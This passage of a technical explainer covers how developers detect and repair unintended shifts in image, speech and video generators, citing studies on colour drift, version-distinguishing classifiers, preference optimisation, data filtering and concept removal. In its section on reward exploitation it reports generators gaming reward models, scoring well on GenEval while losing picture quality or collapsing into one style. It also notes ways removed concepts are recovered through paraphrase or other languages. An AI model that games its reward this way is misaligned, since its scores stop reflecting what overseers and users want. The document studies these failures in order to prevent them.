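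distance = ½ × sum over colours of |share in the fast model − share in the slow model|

Suppose the slow model makes 50% of cars red, 30% grey and 20% blue, and the fast one makes 65% red, 10% grey and 25% blue. The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.20, so a fifth of the cars in one set would have to change colour to match the other.

As with FID, small samples make this distance too large. In the researchers' simulations with 64 pictures, the raw distance averaged about 0.2 even when the models were identical. They therefore estimated how far apart two samples from the slow model would typically be and subtracted that amount.

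After the correction, the average distance ranged from 0.054 for a variant called LCM to 0.303 for NitroFusion-4. Turbo scored 0.254 and DMD2 0.235, and both produced fewer grey objects and more in warm colours. The fast version of FLUX changed in the opposite direction. A developer who looked only at the size of the distance would miss this difference in direction and might apply the wrong remedy. Backgrounds changed less than colours, and lighting and viewpoint changed even less.

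The corrected distance ranks variants well but is poor for deciding whether any change is real, because in the simulations it still raised false alarms 56% of the time. To test for a real change, Yin and colleagues split the pictures in half. The program uses one half to find the directions of change, meaning which colours have become more or less common, and the other half to measure the change in those directions. It then swaps the halves and averages the results. If nothing has changed, the directions from one half are random and the average is near zero. The false-alarm rate with this method was 5.2%.

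Changes in ordinary quality scores (prompt-following, visual appeal, human preference and variety) each explained less than 5% of the variation in the colour shifts. This is expected, because a red car satisfies a prompt for a car as well as a grey one does. When the prompts specified a colour, the distance shrank by 74% to 90% in the five variants tested, which confirms that most of the change was in the choices left to the model.

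A developer can reduce the shift without retraining by generating extra pictures and keeping a selection whose colours match the slow model's. For three variants, this reduced the distance measured by human labellers by 10% to 35%. The method suits a company preparing a stock of pictures, although the extra generation uses up part of the saving. A live service that returns one picture at a time has nothing to select from.

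### Differences nobody thought to ask about

Yin and colleagues found a change in colour because they measured colour. To find differences that nobody has named, a developer can train a classifier to tell which of two models produced an output. Both models receive the same prompts, and the classifier learns from some of the outputs and has to identify the rest. If it does better than chance on prompts it has never seen, the models differ in some consistent way. For two models and equal numbers of outputs, the total variation distance sets the limit:

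best possible accuracy = (1 + distance) / 2

In the car example, where the distance is 0.20, the best guess from colour alone would be right 60% of the time. An accuracy near 100% means the two models' outputs hardly overlap. The test can detect the same kinds of change as the MMD test for hosted services, but the developer can also examine the trained classifier to see how the outputs differ.

Sun and colleagues (2025) used such a test on language models and found that each has a recognisable style. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, repeated it with four models that describe pictures. A classifier identified which model wrote a caption 99.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. In a version with three models, shuffling the words barely affected accuracy, but shuffling the letters reduced it almost to chance, so the classifier relied on the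 choice of words. Accuracy also stayed above 95% when another model paraphrased the captions.

Listing the phrases most typical of each model shows what makes up its style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote about what the lighting suggested, while Gemini 1.5 Pro mentioned slightly low camera angles. A developer could have found the goblins this way without a user complaint, because "goblin" would have appeared near the top of the list.

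*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to four image generators: HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. Each generator made four pictures for each of 1,000 everyday categories. The classifier learned from 800 of the categories and identified the source of every picture from the other 200. It was still right 98.9% of the time on pictures made from prompts that instead described relations between several things.

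People found this much harder. Sixty-nine participants studied nine pictures from each of two generators, then judged which generator had made each of ten new ones. They were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second group, told to compare style, texture and background, reached 71.6%. A trained classifier could reveal which company's picture a voter is looking at, which weakens the anonymity of arena ratings.

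To locate the signal, Peng and colleagues gave classifiers only part of the information in each picture.

| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 100.0% |
| Statistics of fine texture | 99.8% |
| Surface colours with the lighting removed | 99.8% |
| Statistics of colour | 93.3% |
| Distance of each point from the camera | 87.7% |
| A written description of the background | up to 71.8% |
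| A written description of the style | up to 68.8% |
| The outline of the main object | 59.5% |

The rows come from several kinds of classifier, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall order is informative. Texture alone identifies the generator almost perfectly, yet it is the feature users are least likely to notice. A person could describe the differences lower in the table. Qwen-Image draws larger objects than the others, and HunyuanImage uses a wider field of view. In descriptions of the backgrounds, words about windows and brick pointed to HiDream, "warm" to FLUX.2, "sunlit" to HunyuanImage, and "dark" and "green" to Qwen-Image.

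Colour and brightness also carry much of the signal. When the researchers shrank every picture to four pixels, a classifier was still right 84.7% of the time. A colour bias like ChatGPT's yellow cast would survive the shrinking, so this crude version of the test might detect it.

Peng and colleagues compared rival models, which usually differ more than two versions of one model do. A developer who compares versions also has to rule out trivial differences, such as a change in file compression or a new invisible watermark, because the classifier may learn to recognise those instead. Converting every picture to the same size and format helps with compression but may not remove a watermark. As a control, the developer can train the same classifier on two batches from the old version, where its accuracy should stay near 50%.

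A classifier can distinguish two versions with high accuracy even when the change doesn't matter, so the next step is to give it less information. If it can distinguish them by texture but not by written descriptions of the pictures, most users may never see a difference. If descriptions are enough, the developer can find the words typical of each version, look at the pictures classified with the most confidence, and name the difference. A detector can then measure how often it occurs in each version.

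### Captions and the pictures made from them

A developer may also wonder whether a new prompt-rewriting model will change the pictures. To test something close to this, Tao and colleagues gave captions written by three of their models to several image generators and trained a classifier to identify, from the picture alone, which model had written the caption.

The best accuracy was 49.9%, on pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The same type of network reached 76.7% when it sorted real photographs by the collection they came from, so the weak result is not simply a failure of the classifier. When the researchers reduced the captions to keywords, a classifier could still identify the writer 92.9% of the time from the keywords, but only 43.2% from the pictures. The generators therefore lost not only the writers' phrasing but also much of what they had chosen to mention,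 such as fine detail, shades of colour and the placement of objects.

Comparing only the rewritten prompts could therefore exaggerate how much users will notice, because two rewriting models may produce text that is easy to tell apart but lead to similar pictures. However, the classifier judged one picture at a time, and a tendency too weak to identify a single picture can still change the average of thousands. Some words, such as the name of a colour, also directly affect the picture. So the developer should compare the pictures as well as the prompts.

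Together with the results of Peng and colleagues, this gives a rough clue to the cause of an unexplained change. Pictures from different generators were easy to tell apart, but pictures that one generator made from different writers' captions were not. If a classifier can separate last month's pictures from this month's almost perfectly, the image model or the software that produces the file is more likely to have caused the change than the rewriting model.

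### The same test for speech, music and video

The classifier test needs only two sets of outputs, so it can work on sound. For a speech model, a developer could have both versions read the same scripts in the same preset voice, then convert the recordings to one format and loudness and trim the silence at each end. Otherwise the classifier could tell the versions apart just because one is slightly louder. If the preset voices differed, it would learn to recognise the speaker instead of other differences between the versions.

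The developer could then restrict the information the classifier receives, as Peng and colleagues did with pictures. Short slices of the sound, in random order, correspond to texture, while changes in pitch and the length of pauses correspond to layout. If the model composes its own answers, the developer can also run the text version of the test, unchanged, on transcripts. If the classifier can distinguish the versions using only the pauses, the developer would know to listen for hesitations and could measure their length from then on.

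For music, a multimodal model could describe the instruments, tempo and mood of each song, and a classifier trained on the descriptions might show that the new version adds strings to most ballads. Results on still images don't indicate how accurate any of these classifiers would be on sound.

Video needs one more comparison, to detect changes in movement. The developer can train one classifier to tell the two versions apart using clips with their frames in order, and another using the same clips with their frames shuffled. If the first classifier does better, the versions differ in how things move, for example because the camera now drifts forward.

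## Retraining a generator and checking the repair

Once developers can measure a fault, they can repair it in several places: the finished file, the prompt, the training data, the score that training is designed to raise, or one concept in the weights. Editing the file or the prompt takes little effort and is easy to undo, but the model still has the fault. Retraining the model or editing its weights can stop the fault at its source, but often changes other features too.

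### Correcting the output

A formula can correct a fault that is the same everywhere, as Freepik's colour scaling did for the yellow cast. Fixing a missing object usually takes a critic (a multimodal model) to inspect the picture and write an instruction, and an image editor to carry it out. If the picture is still wrong, either the critic or the editor may have failed.

In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes. They generated 2,212 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from GenEval's prompts, and GenEval's detector rejected 1,324 of them. They then gave the same editor instructions from several sources. One set came from GenEval's verdicts, so each instruction named the right correction, such as adding two handbags to make four. Such verdicts aren't available in everyday use, but using them here shows what the editor can do when the critic makes no mistakes.

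| Source of the instructions | Failures repaired (of 1,324) | Correct pictures broken (of 888) |
|---|---|---|
| One general instruction for every picture | 246 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without extra training | 226 | 23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on correct instructions | 420 | 18 |
| GenEval's verdicts | 512 | 0 |

The untrained critic often misdiagnosed the fault. When GenEval counted too few objects, the critic produced instructions to remove objects 84 times and to add them only 33 times, although GenEval may have undercounted in some of these pictures. Training the critic on other prompts nearly doubled the number of repairs.

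Even with correct instructions, 61% of the failures remained, and 68% remained for a stronger generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Wrong counts were the hardest to fix. In a smaller sample, generating a new image with another seed fixed 15 of 58 counting failures, while the correctly instructed editor fixed 13. The main test used GenEval for both the instructions and the scores, which favours the last row of the table. A small human evaluation ranked the critics in the same order but suggested a smaller gain.

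Correcting outputs can also hide a decline in the model. If a new version makes twice as many mistakes and the editor fixes most of them, users may notice little while the operator pays for more edits. The developer should therefore measure outputs before correction as well as after. A live voice conversation leaves little time for correction, although a program can adjust simple properties such as loudness in real time.

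### Changing the prompt

A developer can also add an instruction to every prompt, as OpenAI did for the goblins, or change the instructions of the model that rewrites prompts. Either change takes minutes to make or undo. But it works only if the generator can follow the instruction, and some generators respond to the noun in "no goblins" and draw a goblin.

Clearer wording seldom fixes what a generator does badly. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* tested this by having a critic write a more explicit prompt for each failed picture and having the generator draw the picture again from the same starting noise. The critic accepted only 15% of the new pictures from Qwen-Image-2512, 9% of those from FLUX.2-klein and 7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The test included only cases where the generator had just failed on the original prompt, so an instruction about lighting or colour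 might succeed far more often.

Rewriting prompts can also introduce a new habit of adding detail. The users' prompts had a median length of 10 words, while the critic's rewrites had medians of 22 to 25. Between 59% and 74% of the rewrites mentioned a background or lighting that the user had not asked for.

The fault returns whenever the instruction is absent, so a developer can reveal it by sending the same prompts directly to the image model.

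### Filtering the training data

OpenAI could find its goblin examples by searching for a word, but a visual feature can look different in each image. A goblin can face left, stand half behind a tree or appear as a carving on a door. A yellow tint is even harder to find, because many ordinary photographs have a little of it and someone has to decide how much is too much. Captions help only when they mention the feature, and they rarely mention a slight tint.

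A developer therefore needs a classifier to search the training images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company built classifiers in 2022 to remove violent and sexual images from a collection of hundreds of millions. OpenAI started with a few hundred examples and counterexamples for each category. People then labelled images that the classifier had flagged, which exposed its false alarms.

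To find images the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled set and noted which violent or sexual images they tended to miss. It searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images, and people labelled those too. It then set the cutoff to catch nearly all violent or sexual images. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images broke no rule. OpenAI accepted this because it is much easier to teach a model something later than to remove something it has already learned.

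To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit content when prompted for it, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

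OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too. A word count over all the captions, which took only a few minutes, showed that filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by less than 9%, which seems small next to the change in the pictures of chief executives, but an average over all captions can hide a much larger change in one kind of picture.

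The company's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more influence in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, then gave each image this weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If the filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, dogs make up only a third of what remains. Given equal samples from the filtered and unfiltered collections, a classifier that can tell only cats from dogs would estimate a 0.6 probability that a dog came from the unfiltered collection. The dog's weight would then be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, while a cat's would be 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split.

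OpenAI used a weak classifier because a strong one might learn to imitate the filter. With the weights, one of the two words was 1% less frequent than before filtering and the other 1% more frequent. The model's pictures also became more like those of the unfiltered model. But weights can't restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely.

OpenAI later made its filters less selective. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. Filters with other purposes can also bias the training data. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a common filter that uses CLIP to keep images that match their captions. The filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and it favoured data from Western countries.

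The DALL·E 2 account also describes an unusually complete repair. Early versions of the model sometimes reproduced training images. OpenAI generated pictures for 50,000 training prompts, looked at the closest matches and found a few hundred true copies. Nearly all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the training set, such as the same clock face showing different times. The company removed the near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the training set, and trained a new model.

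In a repeat of the test, the new model reproduced no training images in 50,000 attempts, so its true rate of copying for such prompts is probably below 0.006%. OpenAI had worried that losing so much data would harm quality, so it also asked people to compare the two models. They slightly preferred the new one.

Filtering the data changes nothing in a model that has already learned from it, so the developer has to pay for more training. The new model may still assemble the unwanted thing from parts that remain in the data, for example a goblin from green skin, pointed ears and a small old man. To check the repair, the developer should prompt the new model for the unwanted thing directly, then measure how well it generates people, objects and styles that the filter was not meant to affect.

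### Preference optimisation for text

Preference optimisation works on an existing model. For text, the standard method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, usually shortened to DPO. It minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)] − β log [p(l | x) / p₀(l | x)])

Here x is the prompt, w is the preferred answer and l is the other answer. The model being trained assigns an answer probability p, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns it probability p₀. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original.

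Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer ten times as probable as before and the other answer half as probable. The number inside σ is 0.1 × (log 10 + log 2), or about 0.30, and the loss is 0.55. Before training, both ratios were 1, so the loss was 0.69.

Older methods train a separate reward model on the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to make the generator score higher on it without moving too far from the original model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, for the best solution to that problem, the reward of an answer equals β log(p / p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so comparing them cancels it, and the model's own probabilities can replace the reward model. The loss uses the same kind of formula as arena ratings, with this reward in place of a rating.

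### Preference optimisation for diffusion models

An autoregressive image model can use the DPO loss directly because it assigns a probability to each grid of codes. Computing the probability of a picture from a diffusion model would require adding up the probabilities of every sequence of partly denoised pictures that could lead to it. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) explains how Diffusion-DPO, a 2024 method, avoids this sum.

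The method starts from an upper limit on the loss, which breaks the path from noise to picture into single steps. It then replaces the probability of each step with something the developer can measure, the error in predicting the noise. The program adds noise to both pictures in a pair and has the model in training and the frozen original predict that noise. A model that predicts the noise in a picture more accurately generally gives that picture a higher probability. In the form used in *ColorFLUX* (2026), a study of colouring old photographs, the loss is essentially

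loss = −log σ(−s × [(E_w − E_w⁰) − (E_l − E_l⁰)])

E_w and E_l are the trained model's squared errors on the preferred picture and the other one, E_w⁰ and E_l⁰ are the frozen original model's squared errors on the same two pictures, and s is a scale that includes β.

Suppose training lowers the error on the preferred picture by 0.005 and raises the error on the other by 0.002. The term in square brackets is then −0.005 − 0.002 = −0.007. With a scale of 500, the loss is −log σ(3.5), or about 0.03. Many newer generators use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which the network predicts a direction of travel between noise and picture. The same loss works for them, using the error in the predicted direction.

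But the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the error on the preferred picture rose by 0.001 and the error on the rejected one rose by 0.008, the bracket would again be −0.007 and the loss 0.03, although the model had become worse at both. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that pushing too hard against the rejected picture damages the preferred one. It proposes adjusting each training step so that, to a first approximation, the error on the preferred picture doesn't rise. *PrefPI* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard, a cap on how much the loss can gain from the rejected picture. A developer should also record the two errors separately, because the problem can't be detected from the loss alone.

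Training on pairs of nearly identical samples can also harm a generator. To remove a yellow cast, a developer could pair each yellow picture with a colour-corrected copy and mark the copy as better. Since only the colour would differ, training could not pick up some other difference by accident, as happened to the generator whose preferred images had different average colours. However, *DenseDPO* (2025) warns that when two samples share much of their content, the loss can teach a model to unlearn the shared part. Text models have a similar problem with answers that differ by only a few words. The corrected pairs would therefore need one of the safeguards above.

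Long training causes trouble too. Jiang and colleagues tried Diffusion-DPO on a toy problem with eight clusters of points, four of them marked as good. The trained model missed the ideal result, and with too much training it lost variety. Their remedy is to fine-tune a copy only briefly, then combine it with the original at every denoising step:

prediction = original + w × (fine-tuned − original)

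Setting w to 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the fine-tuned one, and a higher value exaggerates the difference. In reported tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, the method produced better reward scores, a lower FID and more variety than ordinary Diffusion-DPO. It suits repairs because the developer can change the strength of a repair, or switch it off, without retraining, but it requires running two networks at each step.

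### Reinforcement learning for image generators

Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts at the same task, but a flow-matching generator normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise to the picture, so it explores little. Calculating the probability of each step also takes a lot of computation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by adding fresh noise at every step and adjusting the step to compensate, so that the pictures as a whole follow the same distribution as before. Each step is then a random draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, which makes its probability easy to calculate.

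The training method itself, GRPO, comes from text models. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and each picture gets a score relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes, and four pictures show 4, 3, 3 and 2. The counting rule gives them rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the picture with four giraffes more likely and the picture with two giraffes less likely. Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps per picture during training instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast.

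The method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%. In a separate run, the model's accuracy at writing requested text on a sign rose from 59% to 92%. The first run also used GenEval as the reward, so part of that gain could come from images that satisfy GenEval's detector without matching the prompt better. Other results suggest that the model did improve. On objects left out of training, its score rose from 64% to 90%. After training on counts of up to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On another benchmark, its score for placing objects in the picture rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while its score for texture fell slightly.

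### Speech and video

Both kinds of training also work on audio and video, with changes. Liu and colleagues describe F5R-TTS, a 2025 system that applies GRPO to a flow-matching speech synthesiser. It introduces randomness by having the network predict an average direction and a spread around it. The original synthesiser predicts only a direction, so it needs retraining before reinforcement learning can begin, an extra stage that Flow-GRPO avoids.

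For speech, a developer could use word error rate and similarity to the preset voice as rewards. Neither would penalise a flat delivery, and slow, expressionless speech may be easier to transcribe. Listeners therefore have to check the result.

A preference between two videos is often too coarse, because one clip may be better at the start and worse at the end. DenseDPO therefore uses a separate preference for each segment of time, and it reports that even these rough labels improved on ordinary DPO. *RealDPO* (2025) instead uses real footage as the preferred clip in every pair. This gives the generator a good example of natural movement, but real and generated clips also differ in grain, colour and compression, and training could teach the generator those differences as well.

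Liu and colleagues expect reinforcement learning for video to need rewards for realism, smoothness and coherence at once, and say balancing these goals is still difficult.

### Generators that exploit the reward

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and reinforcement learning can exploit its flaws, as the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

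quantity to raise = reward − β × distance from the original model

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward with and without this penalty. They then measured picture quality on unrelated prompts with scoring models not used in training.

| Model | GenEval | Picture quality (DeQA) | Predicted preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
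| Trained without the penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

The two trained models looked equally good on GenEval, which can give full marks to ugly objects, but one of them had lost much of its picture quality.

The damage was different when the reward was PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pictures. Without the penalty, picture quality hardly suffered, but the outputs converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly identical results. Scoring each picture separately could not reveal this loss of variety. With the penalty, the generator kept its variety and its PickScore was almost as high (23.31 compared with 23.41).

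The penalty slows training, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional exploitation on some prompts. It can also hinder a repair. If the original model's images have a yellow cast, the penalty discourages removing the cast as well as changing what is worth keeping. The reward must be strong enough to overcome this and, unlike the evaluation models that favoured saturated photographs, must not have a colour preference of its own.

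### A critic that always wrote sunsets

OpenAI suspected that the goblins had spread partly because it reused a model's outputs as training examples. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports a controlled test of a similar process in image generators that learn from a critic's revised prompts. If a prompt asks for four brown monkeys and the picture shows three, the critic writes a fuller description of the scene with four monkeys. A copy of the generator, called the teacher, receives this description. Training then makes the generator's predictions for the short prompt resemble the teacher's predictions for the fuller description.

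The fuller description might also mention a mossy log and golden light. To test whether such extras pass to the generator, the researchers had the critic describe every scene as lit by a warm sunset, without changing how it diagnosed errors. Before training, 1.4% to 2.7% of the pictures showed a sunset, depending on the generator. After training with two existing methods, 82.1% to 99.6% did. Cold light and vintage film also passed to the generator when the critic always described them.

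The researchers' own method, Hindsight Twins, uses two versions of the critic's description that differ only in the mistake. One has four monkeys on a log at sunset, and the other has three monkeys on the same log at the same sunset. The generator learns from the difference between the teacher's predictions v:

target = v(user's prompt) + strength × [v(corrected description) − v(description with the mistake)]

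The log and the sunset appear in both descriptions, so they largely cancel and leave the change from three monkeys to four. With this method, sunsets stayed at 1.2% to 2.4%.

The researchers then put increasing amounts of the critic's extra scenery back into the target. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with prompt-following scored by GenEval 2's geometric mean.

| Amount of extra scenery in the target | Prompt-following score | Pictures with a sunset |
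|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| 0 (Hindsight Twins) | 30.2 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.2 | 95.4% |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 99.5% |
| 2.0 | 16.0 | 99.6% |

The row for 0.5 is the most worrying because the generator's usual score had improved substantially, yet almost every picture now had a sunset. The score measures only whether a picture contains what the prompt requested, so an unrequested sunset doesn't lower it.

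A critic that mentions sunsets every time is an extreme case. With the ordinary critic, only 4.5% of the revised prompts mentioned warm light, but in one run with the largest amount of extra scenery, 25.9% of the generator's pictures showed sunsets. This single run suggests that training can amplify a critic's weak habit as well as copy a strong one.

Hindsight Twins also has side effects. With the ordinary critic, the share of pictures with plain backgrounds rose from 62.2% to 76.2%. The researchers treat plain backgrounds as a sign that the critic's scenery hasn't carried over, but a user might notice that pictures are now emptier by default. The experiment proves that a critic can pass on its tendencies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's yellow cast arose this way.

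### Image-and-caption loops

Another experiment can look like evidence of the same process. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. LLaVA described each picture, the description became the next prompt, and the cycle repeated 100 times. They ran 700 of these loops from 100 varied prompts. The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and grand interiors.

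The loop is weaker evidence about retraining because neither model's weights changed. It shows which subjects persist through repeated translation between pictures and words, but not whether a generator learns a habit from its own outputs. The set-up may also have favoured dramatic scenes, because LLaVA was told to use "vivid, artistic terms" and at most 50 words. The count of 12 groups depends on the grouping method, which gave 14 to 20 when the researchers analysed each randomness setting separately.

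The study does help to show which model in a chain a habit comes from. In further loops with four image generators and four describing models, the choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from one step to the next, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. If a product's pictures drift towards lighthouses over repeated edits, the developer should examine the describing model before retraining the image generator.

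### Removing a concept from the weights

Sometimes a developer wants a trained model to lose one thing entirely, such as nudity, an artist's style or a person's voice, without paying for a new training run. This matters most for models that people can download. A common approach for diffusion models compares two predictions from a frozen copy of the model, one with the concept's name in the prompt and one with an empty prompt. It then fine-tunes the model towards

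target = empty prompt − η × (named concept − empty prompt)

The bracketed term is what the name adds to the picture, and the minus sign steers the model away from it. A larger η strengthens this effect but does more damage to neighbouring concepts. Removing one painter's style, for example, may also weaken the styles of similar painters.

Removal is often incomplete. Fine-tuning a model to remove a concept may break the link between the name and the picture while leaving most of what the model needs to draw it. Users may then be able to bring the concept back by describing it without the name, prompting in another language or supplying a reference picture. Later fine-tuning may also restore it. In all these cases, the model would pass a test that uses only the removed name.

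A voice can be even harder to remove. Some speech models can copy a speaker from a few seconds of sound without having the person's name or any recordings of them in the training data, so deleting such recordings would not prevent the imitation. The developer has to train the model to use a different voice when it receives a sample of the protected person's speech, while still copying speakers who have given permission.

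To test whether the model can still copy a protected person's voice, the developer can use new recordings of that person and measure how closely the output matches their voice. The test should also include people who sound similar, because a removal that is too broad would stop the model from copying them too. Some samples may still imitate the protected voice, so an operator should keep monitoring the output even after the removal appears to have worked.

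### A checklist for verifying a repair

1. **Set the target before training.** Write down the feature, the detector, the prompts and the size of change that would count as success. Save the old weights and a large sample of the old outputs, including the revised prompts.
2. **Train a control.** Give a second copy of the model the same amount of training without the repair, as OpenAI did when it trained GLIDE on filtered and unfiltered data. A change that appears in both copies comes from the extra training. If the budget allows, repeat the repair with different random choices, because two runs can give different results.
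3. **Measure the fault in each version separately.** Label a random sample from both versions, since retraining can change the detector's error rates as well as the outputs.
4. **Count new failures as well as repairs.** In the LEDGE test, the untrained critic repaired 226 pictures and broke 23, a net gain of 203. The net figure alone would hide the users whose pictures became worse.
5. **Ask for the feature directly.** After a repair to a habit, a prompt for a goblin or a sunset should still produce one. After the removal of a forbidden concept, it should not, and the test should also cover descriptions without the name, other languages and reference images or recordings.
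6. **Use a judge that training did not use.** If the reward came from GenEval, check the result with people or with a scoring model of a different kind. For speech and video, have people listen to and watch whole clips.
7. **Compare many outputs for the same prompt.** Generate at least a few dozen with different seeds and measure how much they vary, because a collapse into one style can leave every single picture looking good.
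8. **Look for changes nobody predicted.** Train a classifier to tell the old outputs from the new ones, then find out what it relies on. Check people, colours, backgrounds and lighting even if the repair concerned only the number of objects.
9. **Test the model alone and the whole product.** Prompt rewriting, filters and automatic corrections can hide a failed repair, or cause a fault that the retrained model does not have.
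10. **Repeat the test after every later round of training.** New data can bring the fault back, particularly if it includes outputs that an older version made before the repair.
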